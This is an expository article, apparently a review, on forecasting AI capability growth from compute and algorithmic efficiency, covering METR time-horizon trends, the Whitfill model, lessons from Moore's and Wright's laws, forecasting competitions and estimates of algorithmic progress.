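*s* × *C*<sup>*r*</sup> / (*s* × *C*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *s*) × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>)

With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, this simplifies to *A*/(*A* + *C*). Compute has an elasticity of 0.5 when the inputs are equal, 0.9 when *A* is nine times as large as *C*, and 0.1 when *C* is nine times as large as *A*.

The effect on a forecast is smaller than one might expect from those numbers. Suppose compute and efficiency start out equal, with compute growing by a factor of 4 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3. Capability at first grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. After five years, compute is 4.2 times as large as efficiency and its elasticity has dropped from 0.5 to 0.19, yet capability still grows by a factor of 3.2 a year, because efficiency, which now matters more, is also growing fast. A forecaster who extended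 the old trend would hardly notice the change, but a regulator who expected a cut in compute to work as well as it would have five years earlier would be badly wrong.

In the strict case, where output equals the smaller input, compute is a perfect single driver as long as it is the smaller one. Increases in efficiency then have no effect on capability, so the forecaster does not need a stable *d* and can also predict the effects of interventions correctly. But the bottleneck can move. Suppose efficiency (*A*) starts at eight times the level of compute (*C*) and doubles each year while *C* quadruples. Capability quadruples annually for three years, until *C* catches up with *A*. From then on capability only doubles each year, and even excellent data from the first three years would not have shown that the slowdown was coming.

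Strict bottlenecks also limit how much a faster input can help. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR considered a developer whose staff spend half their time writing code. If code and the rest of the work are strict complements, faster coding can at most double the amount of code they produce, even if coding takes no time, because the other tasks then fill the whole day. How far compute and researchers can substitute for each other in AI research is a disputed empirical question.

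### A model that reduces everything to compute

Whitfill and colleagues combined several of these routes in their model of METR's time horizon. It separates training compute *C* from experimental compute *E*, which researchers use to try out ideas, and has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

In the equation for *Y*, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and *F* can be any smooth function. The equation for *A* is standard in the economics of ideas. More experiments produce faster progress, and a positive *β* means that each proportional gain is harder to find than the last.

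The derivation takes three steps, with growth rates measured as the yearly change in the natural logarithm.

1. The growth rate of *Y* equals *ε* times the sum of the growth rates of *C* and *A*, where *ε* is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. This follows from the equation for *Y* by differentiation.
2. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>. It can be steady only if those two terms offset each other, which requires *A* to grow at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*.
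3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of all research and development compute, then *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

This is the omitted-factor formula with *a* and *b* both equal to *ε* and *d* equal to *λ*/*β*. But here *d* arises because compute drives algorithms, so the formula should hold under an intervention as well as in an undisturbed forecast.

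METR's horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and found that it also grew at a roughly constant rate, although converting dollars into FLOP involved some guesswork about chips and prices. If both growth rates are constant, *ε* must be constant too, so *F* is a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

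The second step relies on the fast adjustment that Ando and Simon's argument requires. The growth rate of *A* closes half of a small gap to its long-run value in ln 2 / (*λ* × growth of *E*) years. If *λ* is 1 and experimental compute quadruples annually, that takes six months, in line with the paper's description of a half-life "on the order of months". The adjustment takes longer when experimental compute grows more slowly, and the half-life is a year if compute only doubles annually.

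The third step is a convenience, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate in an appendix the error it introduces if training and experimental compute grow at different rates. The error is zero if the growth rates are equal, or if the two kinds of compute have shares proportional to their returns. They find both conditions plausible, but their own inputs do not fit the second. They take training to be a tenth of the total in one appendix and *λ*/*β* to be 0.95 in another, whereas proportional shares would require training to be about half. The step therefore depends on equal growth rates. If training compute grew fourfold a year and experimental compute threefold, the model would understate the growth of the horizon by about a tenth, which is tolerable.

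### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *ε* is constant, plotting log horizon against log training compute for models built with the same methods should give a straight line, and the slope should be the same whatever the methods are. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use almost the same algorithms. Comparing models within a family avoids the problem that a trend over time can't separate *a* from *b*, because *A* stays fixed while *C* varies.

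They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, with less care than METR normally takes, and inferred horizons for Qwen from other benchmarks. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (*R*² = 0.906).

The points level off at the top, though, perhaps partly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same corpus, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute each model would have needed to reach the same loss with the best split between model size and data, then refitted the line. *R*² rose to 0.949, and the slope was 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

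Some curvature remained, and letting the elasticity change with compute raised *R*² again, to 0.972. The fitted elasticity fell as compute grew. The paper calls this weak evidence of concavity, which is a fair description given that the data cover two model families. The concavity would matter a lot if it were real. Slower compute growth delays a one-week horizon by two years in the main version of the forecast, and by seven years with the curved fit.

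The result supports a constant effect of compute when methods are held fixed, which other theories would also predict. It does not test the assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is needed to get from a correlation to a claim about slowdowns. Whitfill and colleagues also use the elasticity to estimate algorithmic progress, by subtracting the growth of training compute from the growth of effective compute that the horizon trend requires. They get about 3.5 times a year, close to an earlier estimate from language-model loss, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 37.

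### Adding researchers

The main model leaves out human labour. In a variant, Whitfill and colleagues replace *E* with a combination of experimental compute and human labour, giving labour a weight of about 0.67. OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. If compute growth halves and hiring continues at that pace, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slows too, because the same investors pay for both, the fall is again 50%.

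Labour has a large weight but makes little difference here because the number of staff grows slowly compared with the number of chips. AI systems that do research could change that. If they made the effective research workforce grow tenfold each year, and compute had previously been quadrupling each year, then under the same equation halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about 28%.

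Whitfill and colleagues state explicitly that their main model excludes a software-only singularity, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves algorithms, the better algorithms yield better AI researchers, and the cycle speeds up without additional hardware. In the model, only experimental compute produces algorithmic progress, so no amount of AI labour can start such a cycle. Because the model rules out the cycle by assumption, it can't serve as evidence that a slowdown in compute would prevent one.

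### One slowdown, three answers

The elasticity of 0.454 makes it possible to compare forecasting methods on a single case. Let training compute grow 4 times a year and efficiency 3 times. Effective compute grows 12 times, the horizon grows by a factor of 12<sup>0.454</sup>, or 3.1, and its doubling time is

12 × ln 2 / (0.454 × ln 12) ≈ 7.4 months.

Now let compute growth fall to 2 times a year. The forecast depends on what the forecaster believes about efficiency.

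| Method | Efficiency growth per year | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the calendar trend | not modelled | 7.4 months | 29.5× |
| Slow compute, leave efficiency unchanged | 3× | 10.2 months | 11.5× |
| Slow efficiency in proportion to compute | 1.7× | 14.7 months | 5.4× |

Before the slowdown, all three methods gave 7.4 months, and no amount of data from that period could have shown which was best. The last row is the forecast from Whitfill and colleagues' model. A forecaster with no theory of research would get the same result by fitting the horizon to compute alone and using the slope of 0.81. That forecaster would be assuming, probably unintentionally, that algorithmic progress slows whenever compute growth does.

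If the model is right, the doubling time moves from the middle row to the last over a few years. With *λ* at 1, and with training and experimental compute slowing together, the doubling time is 10.2 months immediately after the slowdown, about 13 months a year later and about 14 months after two years. Someone who checked after six months might wrongly conclude that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, because it would not yet have fully responded to the slowdown.

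The calendar trend could also turn out right. If efficiency growth happened to rise from 3 to 6 times a year as compute growth halved, effective compute would still grow 12-fold a year and the horizon would still double every 7.4 months.

### Projected delays and the horizons measured since

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its computing costs, as reported in the press. These imply that compute will grow at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under this forecast, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer horizons and stricter reliability because models reach them later, so more of the growth needed to get there happens at the slow rate.

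Most of this hasn't happened yet, so the measurements from 2026 can test the starting trend but not the delays. That trend had pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The levels can be compared only loosely, because the 27-hour figure comes from new and harder tasks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the five-hour horizon measured at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 50 hours within a year, so the old and new tasks probably do not share a scale. Individual measurements are also uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

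The change in the growth rate is harder to explain away, and signs of it appeared before the November measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the revised tasks, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a short post on the revision, notes. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year*, a post written soon afterwards, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

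This undermines one of the two facts behind Whitfill and colleagues' derivation, the horizon's constant growth rate, which they needed to conclude that *ε* is constant. If *ε* is still 0.454 and training compute quadruples each year, efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold a year for the horizon to double every 3.6 months. That is within the range of published estimates, but near the top.

Evidence from inside one company suggests that *d* has changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers an investigation by METR. METR found that capability scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according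 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The model might still hold if experimental compute grew faster, since METR's statement was about training compute and Tadepalli has argued that more compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. But that could hardly be enough on its own. Suppose training and experimental compute had both been quadrupling each year, and the horizon's growth rate then rose by the same factor of 1.9 while training compute kept its pace. With *λ*/*β* at 0.95, experimental compute would have to grow about 50-fold a year to fit the model.

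*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, suggests an explanation for Anthropic's recent speedup that does not involve AI researchers: the company may have benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale reasoning training. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company has sped up only once. The causes of even OpenAI's earlier speedup are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others on three of its four measures, but notes that more inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the reasoning itself all arrived within the same few months.

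The two explanations imply different delays if compute growth slows. If reasoning training caused a single change in slope, horizons might still grow in proportion to compute, only faster than before, and the case for long delays after 2028 would mostly hold. If AI systems now do much of the research, the equation for algorithms lacks an important input, and the delays could be much shorter than Whitfill and colleagues projected.

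## What other technologies show about simple forecasts

Few trends in AI are more than a decade old, so forecasters have had little chance to see how accurate one-driver forecasts remain when the inputs start growing at different rates. Other technologies have longer records, and researchers have used them to test simple forecasts against later outcomes.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two rules dominate the forecasting of technology costs, and each has a single driver. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

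cost = *B* × *e*<sup>−*mt*</sup>

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, replaces the date with cumulative production *X*, the total number of units ever made:

cost = *K* × *X*<sup>−*w*</sup>

Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. If that is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law the cost falls over time at the same rate regardless of how much anyone buys.

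Sahal showed in 1979 that the two laws are often impossible to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *X* = *X*<sub>0</sub> × *e*<sup>*gt*</sup>. Then *t* = ln(*X*/*X*<sub>0</sub>)/*g*, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

cost = *B* × (*X*/*X*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*m*/*g*</sup>

This is Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. As long as *g* stays constant, both laws give the same forecast.

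*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested simple cost-forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Each formula was fitted to data up to a past date and scored on what came next. Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, did best, with Moore's law, which predicts it from time, close behind. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted exponents in Wright's law clustered tightly around the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of production growth.

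Nagy and colleagues also tried formulas with two drivers. One that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. Another that combined cumulative with annual production did worse than Wright's law at long horizons, probably because of its extra parameter.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when cumulative production starts growing faster or slower. Suppose the cost of solar panels falls 10% a year while cumulative production doubles every three years, so that each doubling cuts the cost by 27%. If cumulative production then starts doubling every year and a half, Moore's law still predicts a fall of 10% a year, but Wright's law predicts 19%. After ten years, the cost would be 35% of its starting level under Moore's law and 12% under Wright's. Nagy and colleagues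 had too few such cases to test which law would be right.

### A war that separated the two laws

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found suitable cases in American military production during the Second World War. Output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not grow steadily over time. In peacetime, a lower price attracts more buyers, so a link between production and cost may partly reflect the effect of cost on production. The war removed most of this problem because demand depended mainly on the needs of the battlefield.

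Ford started producing its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 cars a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling throughout, which suggests that the fall did not depend on the current rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues fitted the equation

change in log cost = −*a* − *b* × change in log cumulative production

where *a* is the decline that comes with time alone and *b* is the effect of experience. They used three sets of data.

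| Data | Number of series | *b* without a time trend | *b* with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 54% |

Time and experience both mattered, about equally. Leaving out the time trend raised the estimated effect of experience by nearly 80% in the unit-cost and contract-price data. Because of this omitted-variable bias, a government using Wright's law alone to decide how much to order would expect a doubling of cumulative production to cut unit costs by 6.6%, rather than the 3.7% estimated with a time trend.

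The contract-price result is fragile, because the effect of experience disappears when the model includes a separate time trend for each branch of the War Department. Lafond and colleagues also had no product-level data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war and may account for part of both effects.

### How errors grow with the horizon

A forecaster who accepts a trend still needs to know how far ahead to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of Moore's law on 53 technologies. They took the latest cost and extended it at the average rate of the previous *m* years. Their model treats each year's change in log cost as a fixed average plus a random shock, and the effect of a shock never wears off. The expected squared error *τ* years ahead is then proportional to

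*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*

The *τ* term comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the true average rate. The *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m* term comes from error in estimating that rate, which recurs every year. With five years of past changes, the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years, and the error in the estimated rate accounts for 80% of the squared error at 20 years. With 33 years of past changes, its share at 20 years is 38%.

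Farmer and Lafond made over 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, using only five past changes for each, and the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if shocks were independent, because unusually good or bad years tended to come in runs. Forecasts were more accurate with a longer record, up to the 16 years they could test. This suggests that the underlying rates were not changing quickly, since that would have made old data less useful.

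These results give some support for extending trends, but the choice of technologies favours that method. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and excluded 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Errors also may not average out across a group of technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a test on six energy technologies in which forecasts from experts and from both laws tended to underestimate cost reductions.

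### Computing power in five fields

The closest parallel to forecasting AI from compute comes from older uses of computers. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data from five fields and, for each one, fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Data points |
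|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points (the standard rating scale) | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error falls by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Steady gains required exponential growth in computing power, much as each tenfold increase in training compute has added a similar number of points on some AI benchmarks. The evidence is thinner for protein folding, which had only five data points, and for oil. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies but found the data for three too sparse or unreliable, so they used the remaining company's results after removing a time trend.

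The shares in the table can make computing power look more important than it was. Computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern chess program on a single 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level several years later, with far more computing power. Algorithms improved alongside computers, so the slope of the fitted line includes much of their contribution. Thompson and colleagues cite engineers' experiments in which extra computing power improved results to support a causal reading. Those experiments show that computing power helps, but not that its effect is as large as the slope suggests.

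A higher share of explained variation doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast date. Programs' ratings typically differed from the fitted line by 180 points in chess and 396 in Go. But computing power grew 38% a year in chess and doubled every year in Go, so the typical gap equaled about five years of growth in both games. The explained share is higher in chess partly because the chess data span six decades and so include much more progress.

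### Simple and complex methods

Advocates of simple forecasts often cite a review by Green and Armstrong (2015), *Simple versus complex forecasting*. It covers 97 comparisons from 32 papers, in fields from elections to retail sales. Simple methods were about as accurate as complex ones, or more accurate, in 84% of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average.

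However, Green and Armstrong define a simple method as one its users can understand, and explicitly exclude the number of variables from the definition. Their average therefore doesn't show whether one driver is better than several, and two of their examples give opposite results. In a study of television audiences for sporting events, a regression with one explanatory variable, fitted to 34 past programmes, had errors 37% smaller than regressions with two or three. But for American presidential elections, a model with 27 variables had errors 29% smaller than the best of nine established regression models. It gave all the variables equal weight instead of estimating a weight for each. The number of variables seems to matter less than the number of weights a forecaster has to estimate from a small sample.

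The M competitions, in which teams forecast thousands of data series and organisers score the results, also give mixed evidence. In the first three, simple methods did about as well as sophisticated ones. INSEAD Knowledge reports that in the fourth, M4, which used 100,000 series, pure machine-learning methods did worse than standard statistical ones. But the winner combined the two approaches and was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark. According to *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' account, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations.

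Complex methods beat simple ones more clearly in M5, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. Teams forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales 28 days ahead, using more than five years of daily sales and data on prices, promotions and special events. The winning team's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best simple benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing (an average that gives recent data more weight). Yet only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark, and more than half did worse than a naive forecast. The top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by about 40% for Walmart's total sales but by only 3% for individual products, whose sales are much more erratic.

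A forecaster choosing a method in advance can't count on being among the 7.5% of M5 teams that beat the benchmark. Many teams had produced a better forecast than the one they submitted.

### Why adding a driver can make a forecast worse

Leaving out a relevant driver biases a forecast. Including it removes that bias but adds error, because the forecaster must estimate the driver's effect from limited data. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off.

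Suppose capability depends on two drivers, each measured in standard deviations, and the correlation between them is *ρ*. A forecast based on one driver misses only the part of the other that does not move with it, which has a variance of 1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>. If the omitted driver has a true effect of *β*, leaving it out adds *β*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>) to the expected squared error. Estimating its effect from *n* data points with noise of standard deviation *σ* adds about *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*n*. The extra driver improves the forecast only if

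*β*<sup>2</sup> × (1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>) × *n* > *σ*<sup>2</sup>

*To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) gives the same conditions in words. A model that omits a variable can predict better than the true model when the data are noisy, the omitted variable has a small effect, the predictors are highly correlated or the sample is small.

With 30 data points and a correlation of 0.5 between two drivers, the second is worth including if its effect is larger than about a fifth of the noise. If the correlation is 0.99, which is plausible for two inputs that both grow exponentially, the effect must be larger than 1.3 times the noise. The forecaster would need over 1,100 data points to lower that threshold to a fifth.

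The condition for including the extra driver stays the same when the two drivers stop moving together. Suppose the extra driver ends up a distance *δ* from where its past relation with the other driver would put it. The one-driver forecast is then wrong by *βδ*, while the two-driver forecast has a typical error of *σδ*/√(*n*(1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>)) from misjudging *β*. Both errors grow in proportion to *δ*, so the size of *δ* doesn't affect which is larger. If the data were too weak to estimate *β* while the drivers moved together, including the extra driver will not improve the forecast when they separate.

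Better evidence about *β* has to come from other sources, such as the wartime data or, in AI, training runs that vary one input at a time. Forecasters can also set a parameter by assumption. Farmer and Lafond had too little data to estimate how strongly shocks persisted in each technology, so they used one value for all of them, accepting some bias to get a more stable forecast. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same elasticity as training compute, so they can add algorithms to their model without estimating that elasticity separately.

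### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nagy and colleagues could pool the histories of 62 technologies, whereas the hundreds of AI models and benchmark results come from a single technology over a few years.

The unit of measurement is also less stable for AI. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same today as in 1960, but AI researchers keep replacing benchmarks as models master them. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem with televisions, which got better as well as cheaper.

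AI is also improving unusually fast, and in Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year. A typical yearly shock multiplied or divided that cost by 2.3. AI's time horizon has grown at least threefold a year in recent years, though the rates aren't strictly comparable because the time horizon isn't a cost.

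The largest difference between AI and most other technologies may be that AI systems can help to improve AI, while solar panels can't help to design better solar panels. Computers do help engineers to design better chips, and Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, even without machines that do research. They conclude that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short spans.

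## How much of AI progress comes from compute, algorithms and data

A forecast based on effective compute needs a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers measure how much capability has risen, subtract the rise that extra compute should have produced, and credit the remainder to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that more capital and labour don't explain. The remainder also includes everything the researcher left out, such as better training data, and any errors in the compute figures.

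### Compute needed for a fixed score

The simplest method is to choose a score and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it over time. Mertens and colleagues did this for a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. The first model in their data to reach it, Google's Flan-UL2, used about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with a fiftieth as much. When they included small developers, the minimum compute fell by a factor of close to 8,000.

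The result also depends on the score chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the method to image recognition and found that the compute needed to label 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 20 days. Few models reach the highest scores, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd rate. Anson Ho gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

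The method still gives high rates when it uses many score levels. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. "Catch-up" means matching a capability that somebody has already reached. This is often easier than reaching it first, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's training compute then excludes the compute used for the larger one.

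### Regression on compute and date

The other common method fits one formula to every model in a dataset, with separate terms for compute and date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from the Chinchilla formula and assumes that each parameter and each token became more effective at a constant yearly rate. In its preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year.

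Extending a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues advise caution about this total because they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" divides the improvement in performance between compute and algorithms using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The ranges are wide partly because the split depends on which models one compares. More efficient algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 model to a 2016 one, but only about 7% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3.

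The effects of compute and date are hard to separate because the two rise together, so the estimate depends on old models that used a lot of compute and new ones that used little. With a correlation of 0.95 between log compute and date, the standard errors are 1/√(1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>), or about 3.2, times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated.

In their later paper on the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the effect of compute among models with the same training recipe. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, they plotted capability scores against the logarithm of compute. The average slope was 0.168 on the paper's scale, and the scores of frontier models rose by 0.297 a year beyond what extra compute would explain. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 6 a year (*e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>).

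The slope is uncertain because each generation supplied only four models. A flatter slope means that compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. The slopes from the first two generations imply gains of 5 and 4 times a year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 implies 20 times. Together, the three 95% intervals run from 1 to 50 times.

### When better developers use more compute

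Neither regression method allows for differences in quality between developers, which can bias the result even in a very large dataset. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that the 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute.

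Let *g* be the true growth rate of efficiency and *c* the growth rate of compute, both measured as yearly changes in the natural logarithm. Suppose that among models of the same date, one percent more compute goes with algorithms that are *s* percent better. Whitfill's formula for the bias, which covers dataset size but applies to compute in the same way, then gives an estimated growth rate of

(*g* − *s* × *c*) / (1 + *s*)

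If efficiency really triples each year while compute quadruples, the regression estimates that efficiency grows only 2.0 times a year when *s* is 0.2, and 5.6 times when *s* is −0.2. Fast growth in compute makes the problem worse, because the regression multiplies any error in the estimated effect of compute by the amount compute has grown.

The sign of *s* is unclear. Large companies may have both the most compute and the best engineers, which would make it positive. But a company with better algorithms can lead the market without scaling up as much, which would make it negative.

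Whitfill suspects the bias has made estimates too high. In experiments that held algorithms fixed, the exponent on data was about 0.37, but in the 2024 regression it was about 0.04. The estimated growth rate is the coefficient on the date divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce growth from 3 times a year to 13% a year.

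That correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass, and the two exponents measure different things. The 2024 regression left out the floor *E* from the Chinchilla formula, so its exponent describes total loss, which falls much more slowly than reducible loss. Omitting the floor should also shrink the coefficient on the date, so much of the error would cancel. Ho and colleagues found that including a floor made little difference to their halving time.

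### The main estimates

Prices offer some evidence that doesn't depend on training compute, which many companies keep secret. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. The lowest price for a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that fall could come from companies cutting their profit margins, so the researchers then looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, and competition keeps margins low. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they attributed a gain of about 3 times a year to algorithms.

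This matches the 2024 estimate, but the agreement means little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, points out that the price study measures the cost of running models, while the 2024 estimate measures the cost of training them. The post attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which does not necessarily reduce the cost of training the best model.

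In a review, Ho estimates that training efficiency increases about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate includes gains from training after the initial stage, and Ho presents it as a judgement that could change from day to day.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× after a later recalculation |
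| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability scores of frontier models, with slopes from three Llama generations | 6× | 1× to 50× across generations |
| MIRI | Least compute for each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | author's overall 80% interval is 2× to 200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of open-weight models, April 2024–November 2025 | about 3×, for running models | raw price falls range from 1.7× to 31× across score levels |
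| Ho's review | Judgement from the published estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× |

These differences determine whether compute or efficiency has contributed more to the growth of effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If efficiency tripled each year, compute would account for ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3), or 59%, of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, compute would account for 41%. Across the interval in Ho's review, compute's share could be anywhere from 29% to 70%.

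### Compute, date and developer

Mertens and colleagues gave each developer its own starting level in their regression, which removes part of Whitfill's problem. They did this to test whether leading companies have a "secret sauce", meaning methods or data that others lack. The regression also has a term for compute and one for each of three periods. The table shows how much of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores each factor explains, with the smaller shares rounded.

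| Factor | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 32% | 45% |
| Date | 3% | 5% |
| Developer | 18% | 14% |
| Everything else about the model | 47% | 36% |

Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period and the last, or roughly threefold a year. The date still explains little because compute varied much more, with models at the 95th percentile using over 1,300 times as much as those at the 5th. The whole 7.5-fold gain came between the first period and the second, with none between the second and the third. Shared progress may not have followed a steady yearly rate, or the data may be too noisy to show when it happened.

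Developers differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the advantage was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Efficiency also differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a single developer's models, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how efficient its next one will be.

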